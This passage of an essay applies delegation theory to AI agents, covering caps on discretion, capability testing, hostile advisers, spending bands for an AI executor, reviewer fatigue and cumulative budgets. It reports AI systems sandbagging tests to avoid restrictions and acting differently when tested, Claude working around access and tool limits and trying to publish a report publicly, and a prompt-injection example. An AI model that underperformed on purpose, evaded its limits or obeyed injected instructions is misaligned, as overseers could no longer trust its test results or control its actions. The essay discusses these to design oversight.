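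For example, suppose every manager has a bias of 0.1, but only half of them will learn the right size exactly. The others will get a forecast that is right 30 percent of the time and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Even after a forecast of 1, these weaker managers expect the right size to be only 0.65, so the sizes they want run from 0.45 to 0.75. Headquarters offers every manager a choice between two permitted sets:

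- any size up to 0.6
- any size up to 0.48, or from 0.72 to 0.9

The less informed managers pick the set that stops at 0.6, because 80 percent of the time they would want a size inside the other set's gap. The better informed managers want such a size only 24 percent of the time, so they accept the gap to get access to large projects. Headquarters loses 0.0080 on average when it offers both sets, not counting the loss from the less informed managers' ignorance, which no limit can remove. It would lose 0.0093 with the best single cap and 0.0085 with the best single permitted set.

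### One cap for every manager

Differences in bias are another matter. Bergemann and colleagues consider an AI agent whose bias the principal does not know, again with uniform states and squared losses. They prove that one common cap does at least as well as any menu of permitted sets. If b̄ is the average bias and σ² is its variance, the best cap is

c = 1 − √(b̄² + σ²).

The formula holds if the bias is never negative or larger than the cap. When headquarters knows the bias, the variance is zero and the formula reduces to 1 − b.

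If the manager's bias is known to be 0.1, the cap is 0.90. If 0.1 is only the average bias and the standard deviation is 0.2, the cap falls to about 0.78. Biases would have this average and standard deviation if, for example, four managers in five had no bias and the fifth had a bias of 0.5.

| Cap | Loss from an unbiased manager | Loss from a manager with a bias of 0.5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
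| None | 0 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 0.90 | 0.0003 | 0.142 | 0.029 |
| 0.78 | 0.004 | 0.115 | 0.026 |
| 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.083 | 0.050 |

Uncertainty about the bias lowers the best cap even if the average bias stays the same, because the harm from raising the cap grows faster than the bias, while the benefit is the same whatever the bias. If the bias doubles, there are twice as many states in which the manager was already building too much at the cap, and the average error in them is twice as large, so the harm quadruples. Headquarters must therefore weigh the benefit against the average of the squared bias, which is larger than the square of the average bias. In the example, the harm comes entirely from the one manager in five who is biased.

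The common cap still equals the average right size of the projects that reach it, but the average now covers all managers. Headquarters can therefore use the sampling test described earlier on a mixed group without finding out which managers are biased.

A menu fails here because headquarters cannot deter biased managers from choosing a high cap without losing too much itself. It could attach a gap to the high cap, as it did for the better-informed managers. But under squared losses, a gap increases headquarters' loss by as much as the manager's, and a gap in the middle of the range is equally likely to affect managers with different biases.

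Bergemann and colleagues prove this idea. They replace each permitted set in a menu with a cap that the manager who chose it finds equally good, and show that this never hurts headquarters. The managers' choices imply that the caps rise with bias. Headquarters prefers lower caps for more biased managers, so it does at least as well by giving everyone a single cap in between.

The average bias and the standard deviation of the bias have interchangeable effects on the best cap. An average of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a cap of 0.78, as does an average of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their effects on headquarters' loss differ, and more uncertainty can even reduce the loss. A manager whose bias is known to be 0.4 causes a loss of 0.0747 under the best cap. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.5, the loss is 0.0726, because the less biased manager uses discretion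 well and the cap limits the harm from the more biased one. At an average bias of 0.1, however, uncertainty increases the loss, from 0.0087 when the bias is known to 0.0154 when it is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2.

Being able to impose a cap can therefore change which agent a principal should want. Bergemann and colleagues consider training methods that make an AI less biased on average but make its remaining bias harder to predict. In their numerical example, a designer who must give the AI full discretion chooses a method with an average bias of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.11. A designer who can impose a cap accepts a standard deviation of 0.20 to lower the average bias to 0.28.

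### How much the common cap depends on the assumptions

Squared losses matter both for the level of the cap and for the case against menus. If losses grow with the error raised to some power k, the same calculation gives

c = 1 − (average of bᵏ)^(1/k).

When losses are proportional to the error, k is 1 and only the average bias matters. The cap in the example is then 0.90, the same as if the bias were known. When k is 4, the cap is 0.67. A principal who especially fears large errors should therefore respond more strongly to uncertainty about the agent's bias.

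Tanner proves that a single cap is best when the loss exponent is 2 (squared loss) or higher. For lower exponents, a menu is always better if every possible bias is below 0.5.

A variant of Tanner's example shows how such a menu works. Suppose losses are proportional to the error and biases of 0.1 and 0.4 are equally likely. The best single cap is 0.75. Headquarters can instead let the manager choose between two sets of sizes. The first runs from 0.4 to 0.74. The second allows anything up to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.75. A manager with the larger bias chooses the first, because they never want a size below 0.4 and may want one in the second set's gap. A manager with the smaller bias chooses the second to keep the sizes below 0.4. The menu lets headquarters lower the cap for the more biased manager, but it cuts headquarters' average loss by less than 1 percent, which a firm would probably not find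 worth the extra complexity.

The assumption that the bias is never negative is easier to relax. Suppose the manager is equally likely to want 0.1 too much or 0.1 too little. Headquarters can add a floor to the cap and permit sizes from 0.1 to 0.9. The cap restrains only a manager who wants too much, and the floor restrains only a manager who wants too little, so headquarters does as well as if it knew the direction of the bias. If the possible biases differ in size as well as direction, a limit meant for one manager can also restrain the other. With biases of +0.1 and −0.3, the best floor is about 0.22, although it would be 0.3 if headquarters faced only the second manager.

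When large needs are rare, uncertainty about the bias can tighten the cap much more than in the uniform case. With the density 2(1 − θ) used earlier, the best cap for a known bias of 0.1 was 0.8. If one manager in five has a bias of 0.5 and the rest have none, the best cap drops to 0.5, because a manager who asks for a large project is much more likely to be biased than to have found a very good market.

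Headquarters also needs credible probabilities for the bias, which may be hard to get. In the uniform example, the best cap is 0.84 if one manager in ten has the bias of 0.5, and 0.68 if four in ten do. A principal with no such estimate could plan for the worst. In a model by He and colleagues, where the principal also has no probabilities for the states, the rule designed for the maximum bias keeps the same worst-case guarantee if the bias could be anything from zero up to that maximum. But this protection can greatly lower the principal's average payoff when biased managers are uncommon. In the example, a cap of 0.5, the best one for a manager known to be biased, is no better on average than no cap. If headquarters has many similar decisions to delegate, it can use a ranking or quota, as described earlier, which doesn't depend on the size of the bias.

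### Limits that depend on test results

Companies often test an AI system before deciding what it may do. Bergemann and colleagues ask how the cap should depend on the results when the AI can fail a test on purpose, which is called sandbagging, but cannot pass one beyond its ability. In their model, capability is the largest action the AI can carry out. The principal knows how bias varies with capability but not how capable this particular AI is.

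Suppose an AI is equally likely to be able to carry out actions only up to 0.8, or any action at all.

| | Cap for the less capable AI if headquarters knew which it was | Cap for the more capable AI if headquarters knew which it was | Best caps using tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias falls with capability, from 0.4 to 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 and 0.9 |
| Bias rises with capability, from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.71 for both |

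When the more capable AI is less biased, it gets the looser cap, so it has no reason to hide its capability. The less capable AI would also prefer the looser cap, but it can't pass the test. Headquarters therefore does as well by testing as it would if it knew the AI's capability and bias.

When the more capable AI is more biased, headquarters would like to give it the tighter cap. But the AI could then deliberately fail the test, be mistaken for the weaker system and get the looser cap of 0.8. The best headquarters can do is impose the same cap on both, which doesn't require a test. Its average loss is then 0.047, compared with 0.042 if it knew which AI it had.

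Tests have some value if bias is highest at intermediate capability. Headquarters should give one cap to a middle group and a looser one to the most capable systems, which can prove they are not in that group. Bergemann and colleagues consider only caps in this part of their work. A more complicated permitted set can sometimes do better, though caps did nearly as well as the best set in their simulations.

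AI companies' safety policies generally require stronger safeguards as measured capability rises. This gives an AI that cares about having fewer restrictions a reason to sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on tests after learning that a high score would trigger restrictions. Methods that expose hidden capabilities, such as adding a little noise to a model's internal workings, would weaken the result, because a capable AI would find it harder to pass for a weak one.

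The right policy is hard to choose in practice because it depends on whether more capable systems are more or less biased, and we cannot determine that from capability tests alone.

### An adviser that may be hostile

A cap works because even a biased manager, like the principal, wants larger projects in better markets. An agent that wants to harm the principal does not share this preference. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) studies how much a designer should rely on an AI adviser whose aims may be the same as the designer's or exactly opposite.

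The designer decides which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The designer knows from past data what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones. The designer gives the AI another fact about each patient, and the AI reports how that fact relates to the need for treatment. The designer then treats any group in which at least half of the patients appear to need it. A hostile AI can lie, but its report has to be consistent with the overall share the designer already knows.

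Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the AI sees only an attribute that separates 1 percent of patients from the other 99 percent. It can claim that everyone in the small group needs treatment. It cannot get the large group treated, because at least half of that group, or 49.5 percent of all patients, would have to need treatment, and the designer knows that only 25 percent do. A hostile AI can therefore cause at most 1 percent of patients to be mistreated, and a helpful one can correctly identify at most 1 percent.

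The designer can raise both figures together, up to 25 percent, by letting the AI single out more patients. If the designer will accept at most 10 percent of patients being mistreated, it should choose attributes that single out no more than 10 percent in total. The efficient frontier is Fudenberg and Liang's term for the best available combinations of best-case and worst-case payoffs. When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, the frontier is a straight line, and each additional unit of possible benefit adds one unit of possible harm.

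The exchange gets worse when between one-third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, because the AI then has more ways to lie.

| Patients who need treatment | Patients singled out by the attribute | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1% | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| 25% | 25% | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 40% | just under 20% | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 40% | 40% | +0.40 | −0.60 |

In the last row, the attribute might identify exactly the 40 percent who need treatment. A hostile AI can report that none of these patients need treatment and that two-thirds of the others do, which matches the known total of 40 percent. The designer then treats only the 60 percent who don't need it.

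How far the designer should trust the AI depends on the weight the designer puts on the worst case. Fudenberg and Liang suggest that one can read this weight as the probability that the AI is hostile. If 25 percent of patients need treatment, the designer should trust the AI fully when the weight is below one-half and give it no information when the weight is above one-half. If 40 percent need treatment, the designer should trust the AI fully when the weight is below one-third, let it single out just under 20 percent of patients when the weight is between one-third and one-half, and give it no information when the weight is higher.

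Limiting the number of cases is useful because it requires no estimate of the AI's bias in each one. It does require reliable data on the share of patients who need treatment. If the designer didn't know that the true share was 25 percent, a hostile AI could get more patients treated. The best and worst cases assume that the additional attribute predicts need perfectly. Most attributes predict need less accurately, so the actual benefits and harms would usually be smaller.

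### Whether to delegate at all

A principal can benefit from using an agent that is not fully aligned. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) compares letting an AI make any decision with delegating only certain kinds. Letting it make any decision requires near-perfect alignment. A principal who learned what the AI believes and values would have to come to share its preferences between actions. Delegating only certain kinds of decisions requires much less alignment.

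Their example is a bet that pays $1 if it rains. The principal thinks rain has a 50 percent chance. The AI always puts the chance at 60 percent when it is going to rain and at 40 percent when it isn't, so its cautious forecasts understate what it knows. If the bet costs 45 cents, the principal would take it and gain 5 cents on average. The AI would take it only when it was going to rain, for an average gain of 27.5 cents. If the bet costs 90 cents, the AI turns it down even when it is going to rain, and a principal who knew how cautious the AI was would object. But without the AI, the principal would have turned it down too. Delegating is not worse at any price, although the principal and the AI sometimes disagree about what to do.

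Herrmann and colleagues compare delegating with not delegating, and a cap further weakens the condition for delegating. In the uniform example, full discretion is better than a fixed project of 0.5 only if b̄² + σ² is below 1/12. With a well-chosen cap, some discretion is worthwhile if there is any chance that the bias is below 0.5. Under a cap of 0.5, a manager with a larger bias always builds 0.5, so headquarters does no worse than with a fixed project, while a less biased manager builds something smaller in poor markets.

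The comparison changes if the agent's abilities affect which decisions come up. An AI that can negotiate automatically, for instance, may get into high-stakes negotiations that a person would never have started. Herrmann and colleagues call this the agent's reach. The principal then has to compare how well the AI would handle the problems it would face against how well the principal would handle a different set. Greater reach can justify using a less aligned agent if it opens up better opportunities, and it can rule out a well-aligned one if it leads mostly to worse problems.

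## Sizing the tolerance band of an AI executor

An AI executor often learns that a plan has gone wrong before the person who approved it does. Suppose a company approves a plan for 20 training events and hands it to an executor. When a venue closes or a trainer falls ill, the executor must repair the plan, usually by spending more than the company approved. The company must decide how far the executor may depart from the plan without asking.

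Suppose each of 20 repairs needs between nothing and £1,000 of extra spending, with all amounts equally likely. On average, the executor spends £100 more than it should, with a standard deviation of £100. Spending £100 too much or too little on a repair does £20 of harm. Overspending does less harm than the amount overspent because the money buys something, such as a better room. As in the standard model, doubling the error quadruples the harm.

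### Choosing what to limit

A spending cap doesn't prevent a cheap repair that delays an event by a month, drops half the course or sends the wrong email to every customer. The company needs limits on time and scope as well as cost, and a separate rule for steps it can't undo. It can cap delays in days the same way it caps spending. For scope, a list of permitted suppliers, systems and recipients usually works better than a number.

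*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) calls the set of actions an AI agent may take on its own a delegation envelope. The agent acts freely inside it, asks at the boundary, and escalates or does nothing outside it. In the paper's example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin class stays the same, and the fare rises by no more than 200. The limit of 200 was invented for the example.

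Their envelope also covers the evidence the agent uses. The agent must work from the current travel policy and from airline prices less than 15 minutes old. A rebooking based on an outdated policy would be unauthorized even if the fare was within the cap.

When a step is irreversible, the company can often still let the agent do the part that can be undone. Armesto and Kolb suggest letting an agent draft a message but not send it, hold a fare but not buy the ticket, or isolate a computer but not delete its data. A hold also means the company loses less by waiting for a human check, because the option stays available in the meantime.

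### Estimating the executor's bias

The company can estimate the bias from a log of past repairs. A reviewer takes a random sample and decides what each repair should have cost, without seeing what the executor spent. The average difference between the executor's spending and the reviewer's figures is the executor's average bias, and the spread of those differences gives the standard deviation. The reviewer's figures also show how much extra spending repairs usually need.

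If a cap was already in force, the log understates the bias, because the executor may have spent more without the cap on the repairs that reached it. The company should estimate the bias only from repairs that needed much less than the cap. It should not select repairs by what the executor spent, since that would leave out the most wasteful ones.

Reviewers make mistakes, which makes the executor look more erratic than it is. If the measured standard deviation is £117 and the reviewers' errors have a standard deviation of £60, the executor's true standard deviation is about £100, because 117² is roughly 100² + 60². The company can measure the reviewers' errors by having two reviewers judge the same repairs independently.

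When setting the cap, it doesn't matter whether the executor overspends because it favors expensive repairs or because it misjudges them, as long as its errors are unrelated to what the repair needs. That condition fails if an executor with poor information guesses a middling amount every time. It will then overspend on small repairs and underspend on large ones, like the manager who avoids extremes, and a cap may be the wrong kind of limit.

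### Setting the cap

The formula for an uncertain bias puts the cap below the largest possible need by the square root of the average squared bias:

£1,000 − √(100² + 100²) ≈ £859,

or about £860. To check this, suppose the executor overspends by nothing on half of its repairs and by £200 on the other half, which gives the right average and standard deviation.

| Cap on each repair | Average harm per repair |
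|---|---|
| None | £40.00 |
| £1,000 | £34.70 |
| £900 | £31.30 |
| £860 | £30.90 |
| £800 | £32.00 |
| £700 | £40.70 |
| £500 | £98.00 |

With no cap, average overspending accounts for £20 of the £40 harm, and the spread in overspending accounts for the other £20. The best cap removes about a quarter of the harm. About 24 percent of repairs reach this cap, and their average need is £859, as the rule for the best cap requires.

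The exact size of the cap is not important. A company that ignored the spread would set it at £900 and lose only about 40p more per repair. But a cap of £700 is slightly worse than no cap.

### Deciding whether to pay for a check

Discretion causes about £40 of harm per repair, so a human check is worth making if it costs less than that. It would be worth making at £15 but not at £60.

If each check costs £15, the company does better by checking every repair than by using the best cap, which leaves £31 of harm. No repair is worth checking at £60, because the cap does at most £40 of harm, when a repair needs £1,000 and gets £859.

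When each check costs £15, the company can do slightly better by not checking small repairs. The best cap with an escape clause lets the executor spend up to £122 without asking, and has a person check any repair that needs more than £209. The average cost, including checks, is £12.90 per repair. But a person has to check 79 percent of the repairs, or about 16 of the 20.

The comparison with £40 is approximate because it assumes that a check always reveals the right amount, that all needs are equally likely and that the company has measured the bias correctly. A sample of 25 repairs gives the average bias only to within about £20, and sometimes the error will be about £40. If the true average is £60, the break-even price of a check is £27, and if it is £140, the price is £59. In both cases the £15 check is worth buying and the £60 check is not, but a £35 check is worth buying only if the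 average is £140.

The cost of discretion also depends on how much harm an error does. If the company can't get refunds and a £100 error does £200 of harm, discretion costs £400 a repair and the £60 check is easily worthwhile. The best cap without checks stays at £860, because the harm from every error has grown by the same factor of ten.

The company should also find out what causes the spread in the bias. Suppose half of the repairs involve venues and half involve trainers, and the executor overspends by £200 on every venue but doesn't overspend on trainers. The company can then give the executor full discretion over trainers and limit only what it spends on venues.

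| | One band for all repairs | Separate bands for venues and trainers |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | £30.90 | £29.30 |
| Checks at £60 | £30.90 | £23.10 |
| Checks at £15 | £12.90 | £6.60 |

Separate bands save little if the company makes no checks, because even the best cap on venues still allows most of the overspending. They save much more when the company can check, because it no longer pays to check trainers. The £60 check, which was too expensive for repairs in general, is worthwhile for venues.

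### Whether people really check

An approver who gets too many requests stops examining them, and evidence from deployed agents suggests that this happens quickly. Users of Claude Code, an AI coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They are much more critical of its plans, rejecting 39 percent.

A high approval rate could mean that most requests are harmless. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

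An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for many users. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that need less supervision. Even so, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if frequent requests tire people.

Many users also widen the limits themselves. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and most of these rules allow almost anything. New users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*), and users with 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent (Resilient Cyber, *The Human in the Loop Illusion*). The experienced users may have learned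 that the agent is reliable, or they may just be tired of being asked.

For the company with the training events, a £15 check that saves £40 when the reviewer corrects a problem is worthwhile only if the reviewer does so at least 37.5 percent of the time. A reviewer who caught only 13.6 percent of problems would save about £5 per £15 check. Reviewers may catch overspending on a venue at a different rate from dangerous commands, so the company should measure its own reviewers by occasionally inserting a request that they ought to refuse.

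Reviewers may also have good reasons of their own not to check. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker puts in the effort, but much of the harm from mistakes falls on the employer. In this model, workers who differ only slightly in their ability to check can end up working in completely different ways.

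A better AI can make the results worse. In the paper's main example, the worker gets the task right 75 percent of the time, and success is worth 14 more to the worker than failure. Suppose doing the task takes effort worth 1, and the worker cannot spot the AI's mistakes. If the AI is right 67 percent of the time, delegating lowers the worker's expected payoff from the task by 14 × 0.08 = 1.12, which is more than the effort avoided, so the worker does the task. If the AI improves to 68 percent, the loss is only 0.98 and the worker delegates. The success rate then falls from 75 to 68 percent.

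Even a careful reviewer can lose control of a decision if the executor chooses which options the reviewer sees. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that an AI system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even if managers formally approve every decision. Suppose the executor offers a £900 hotel and a £950 conference center. The reviewer can pick either, but may never learn that a £400 community hall was available. The company could require each request to include the cheapest workable option and the option of postponing the event, and have someone search independently in a few cases.

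### Adding a cumulative budget

A cap on each repair doesn't stop the executor from overspending a little on all of them, so the company can add a budget for the whole plan. If the executor had no bias, 20 repairs would cost about £9,800 on average under the £860 cap. The company might, for example, set the total budget at £12,600.

| Executor's bias | Average total for 20 repairs | Chance of exceeding £12,600 |
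|---|---|---|
| None | £9,800 | 1% |
| £100 on average, varying from repair to repair | £11,300 | 14% |
| £300 on every repair | £14,100 | 96% |

This budget rarely constrains a good executor, and it almost always stops one that has become much more wasteful. A tighter budget would also restrain ordinary overspending, but repairs come up one at a time, and an executor that spent most of it early might have too little left for a serious problem later.

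The budget must cover everyone who works on the plan, including other AI agents that the executor brings in. Otherwise, the executor could split one large repair among several agents, each with its own cap. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that an agent passing on part of a task should hand over only the permissions needed for that part.

Permitted actions, like sums of money, can add up to something that isn't allowed. Armesto and Kolb point out that an institution may allow the same person to draft payment instructions and approve payments, but not to do both for one payment. A company that checks each step separately wouldn't notice if someone did both.

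### What happens at the edge

The company also has to decide what the executor should do when a repair needs more than the band allows. If checks are worthwhile, the executor should ask. If they aren't, in the model it spends up to the cap and accepts a slightly worse repair. This works for catering, where £860 buys almost as much as £900, but not when the only available venue costs £950 and £860 buys nothing. For such cases the company needs a default that is always available, such as moving the event online.

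Tomašev and his colleagues propose letting a system reassign a failed task automatically if the task can be undone, but requiring it to stop at once or bring in a person if the task is critical and irreversible. They also suggest a waiting period before a task can be reassigned again, so that it doesn't bounce between barely qualified agents. They do not test this proposal for how networks of agents should work.

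A blocked executor may look for another way to finish the job, and that way may be worse. When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the system goes back to asking the user to approve each action. The check is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. To take such an action, the user has to turn off automatic mode or run the command personally.

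The company should apply similar limits to failed repairs. If the executor has tried three venues and none fits the band, a fourth attempt will probably stretch the rules on quality or location. At that point, a person may see that the plan itself needs to change.

### Revising the band

After about 100 repairs, or five plans of this size, roughly 24 will have reached the cap. The company can then apply the sampling test described earlier by comparing the average amount those repairs really needed with the £860 cap. With 24 repairs, that average is accurate to within about £20, so the company shouldn't react to a £10 difference.

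Tomašev and his colleagues propose giving agents more authority as they build a record. An agent that has earned little trust would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation would work with little interference. This agrees with the result that a less biased agent should have a higher cap. They also warn that an agent can improve its record by accepting only easy tasks. The company should therefore compare repairs of similar difficulty, and a good record with catering should not raise the cap on venues.

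An executor's willingness to ask for help could also be evidence about its bias. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) note that a badly aligned system loses more from human intervention than a well-aligned one, because the human is more likely to change its decision, so seeking human input might show that a system is well aligned. But they add that a strategic system could exploit this by asking often about choices on which it expects agreement and staying silent about the rest. The company should therefore check a sample of the repairs the executor made without asking, however often it asks about others.

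When the developer releases a new version of the model, the company has to estimate the executor's bias again. The old log is still evidence of what repairs need, but it may be a poor guide to the new executor's bias. Suppose the company keeps its estimate of the average bias at £100 but doubles the standard deviation to £200. The cap falls to about £780, and the break-even price of a check rises from £40 to £100. The £60 check is now worth making until the company has logged enough repairs to narrow its estimate.

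### Which assumptions carry over to AI

Delegation theory can apply to an AI even if it doesn't want things as a person does. Bergemann and colleagues note that a system whose choices are coherent and stable can be described as if it were maximizing something. The company needs to know only that the executor reliably spends more than it should.

Software makes some parts of the theory easier to apply. A payment system can refuse £861 as reliably as £10,000, whereas a government can break its own deficit limit. A company can also program the executor's escape clause to turn down small requests automatically, so no one is tempted to make an exception. And it can run the executor on hundreds of old repairs before giving it any money, although some models can distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested.

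Exact enforcement works only for limits that are built into the software and configured correctly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

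An AI executor may not stay within the limits set for it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, or used URL-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool.

Training rewards can replace the payments that the standard model rules out. These rewards are only numbers, so a developer can make them as large as it likes without spending more money. Bergemann and colleagues show that, in principle, rewards can work even through an imperfect supervisor. In their model, a biased monitor can't do the task itself but can see how biased the AI is, and it chooses among reward schedules that the designer draws up. With the right set of schedules, the AI takes exactly the action the human wants.

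The company that buys an executor usually can't use this method, because the developer controls the training. Park tested how far instructions can make up for that, using 20 business scenarios with two options each. After alignment training, Meta's Llama model was much less able to change its recommendation when the context justified it. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so. Telling the executor to be thrifty may therefore change little, and the company may have to rely on the band.

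The theory fits less well when many executors share one bias. A firm with 20 managers can expect some to be extravagant and others careful, but 20 copies of one model may all make the same mistake. In the example, if the bias varies independently from repair to repair, total overspending on 20 repairs without a cap is usually within about £450 of £2,000. If instead the model's bias is either zero on every repair or £200 on every repair, the total is either nothing or £4,000. The formula gives the same cap in both cases because the average harm per repair is the same, but a company that fears large losses should choose a lower cap when the bias is shared.

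An outsider can also change an executor's behavior mid-task. For example, a supplier's web page might contain hidden instructions to book its most expensive package, an attack called prompt injection. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its newer models with the automated check on, while 5.83 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar review mode. No estimate from past repairs would include this kind of bias, so the company needs the hard cap and the budget even for an executor with an excellent record.

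### Repairs that no one thought to limit

The executor's bias may also lie in something the company never measured. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that designers should expect the objectives they give an AI to be incomplete, as employment contracts are. No contract can cover every situation, because its writers can't foresee everything and some of what they want is hard to describe or verify.

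When a company limits something it can measure, such as spending, the things it can't measure may get worse. Economists have long warned that teachers paid for test scores will neglect whatever the tests leave out. Similarly, an executor that reaches its spending cap might book a venue without wheelchair access because it can't afford any other. If the company can't set a minimum for quality, it may do better to set the spending cap a little higher than the formula gives.

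People fill many of the gaps in their contracts without being told. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person hired for the same job would walk around the vase, even if the contract didn't mention it, because they know others would blame them or make them pay if they broke it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think AI systems will need to draw on the norms and institutions around them, as people do.

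A general instruction to disturb as little as possible would not be enough, because the robot should break the vase if it has to when the boxes hold medical equipment that patients urgently need. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) makes the same case for language models, which have far too many possible outputs for anyone to specify the right one in every situation.

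Claude Code's automated check can block some actions that no one has listed, because it looks for anything destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A spending cap would not have prevented this, because publishing was free, but the check blocked it and prompted the user for a decision.

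The check misses some dangerous actions, so the company should also require the executor to ask before its first repair of each kind. A reviewer can then decide whether that kind needs its own limit. These requests will be rare after the first few plans, so the reviewer is more likely to read them properly.
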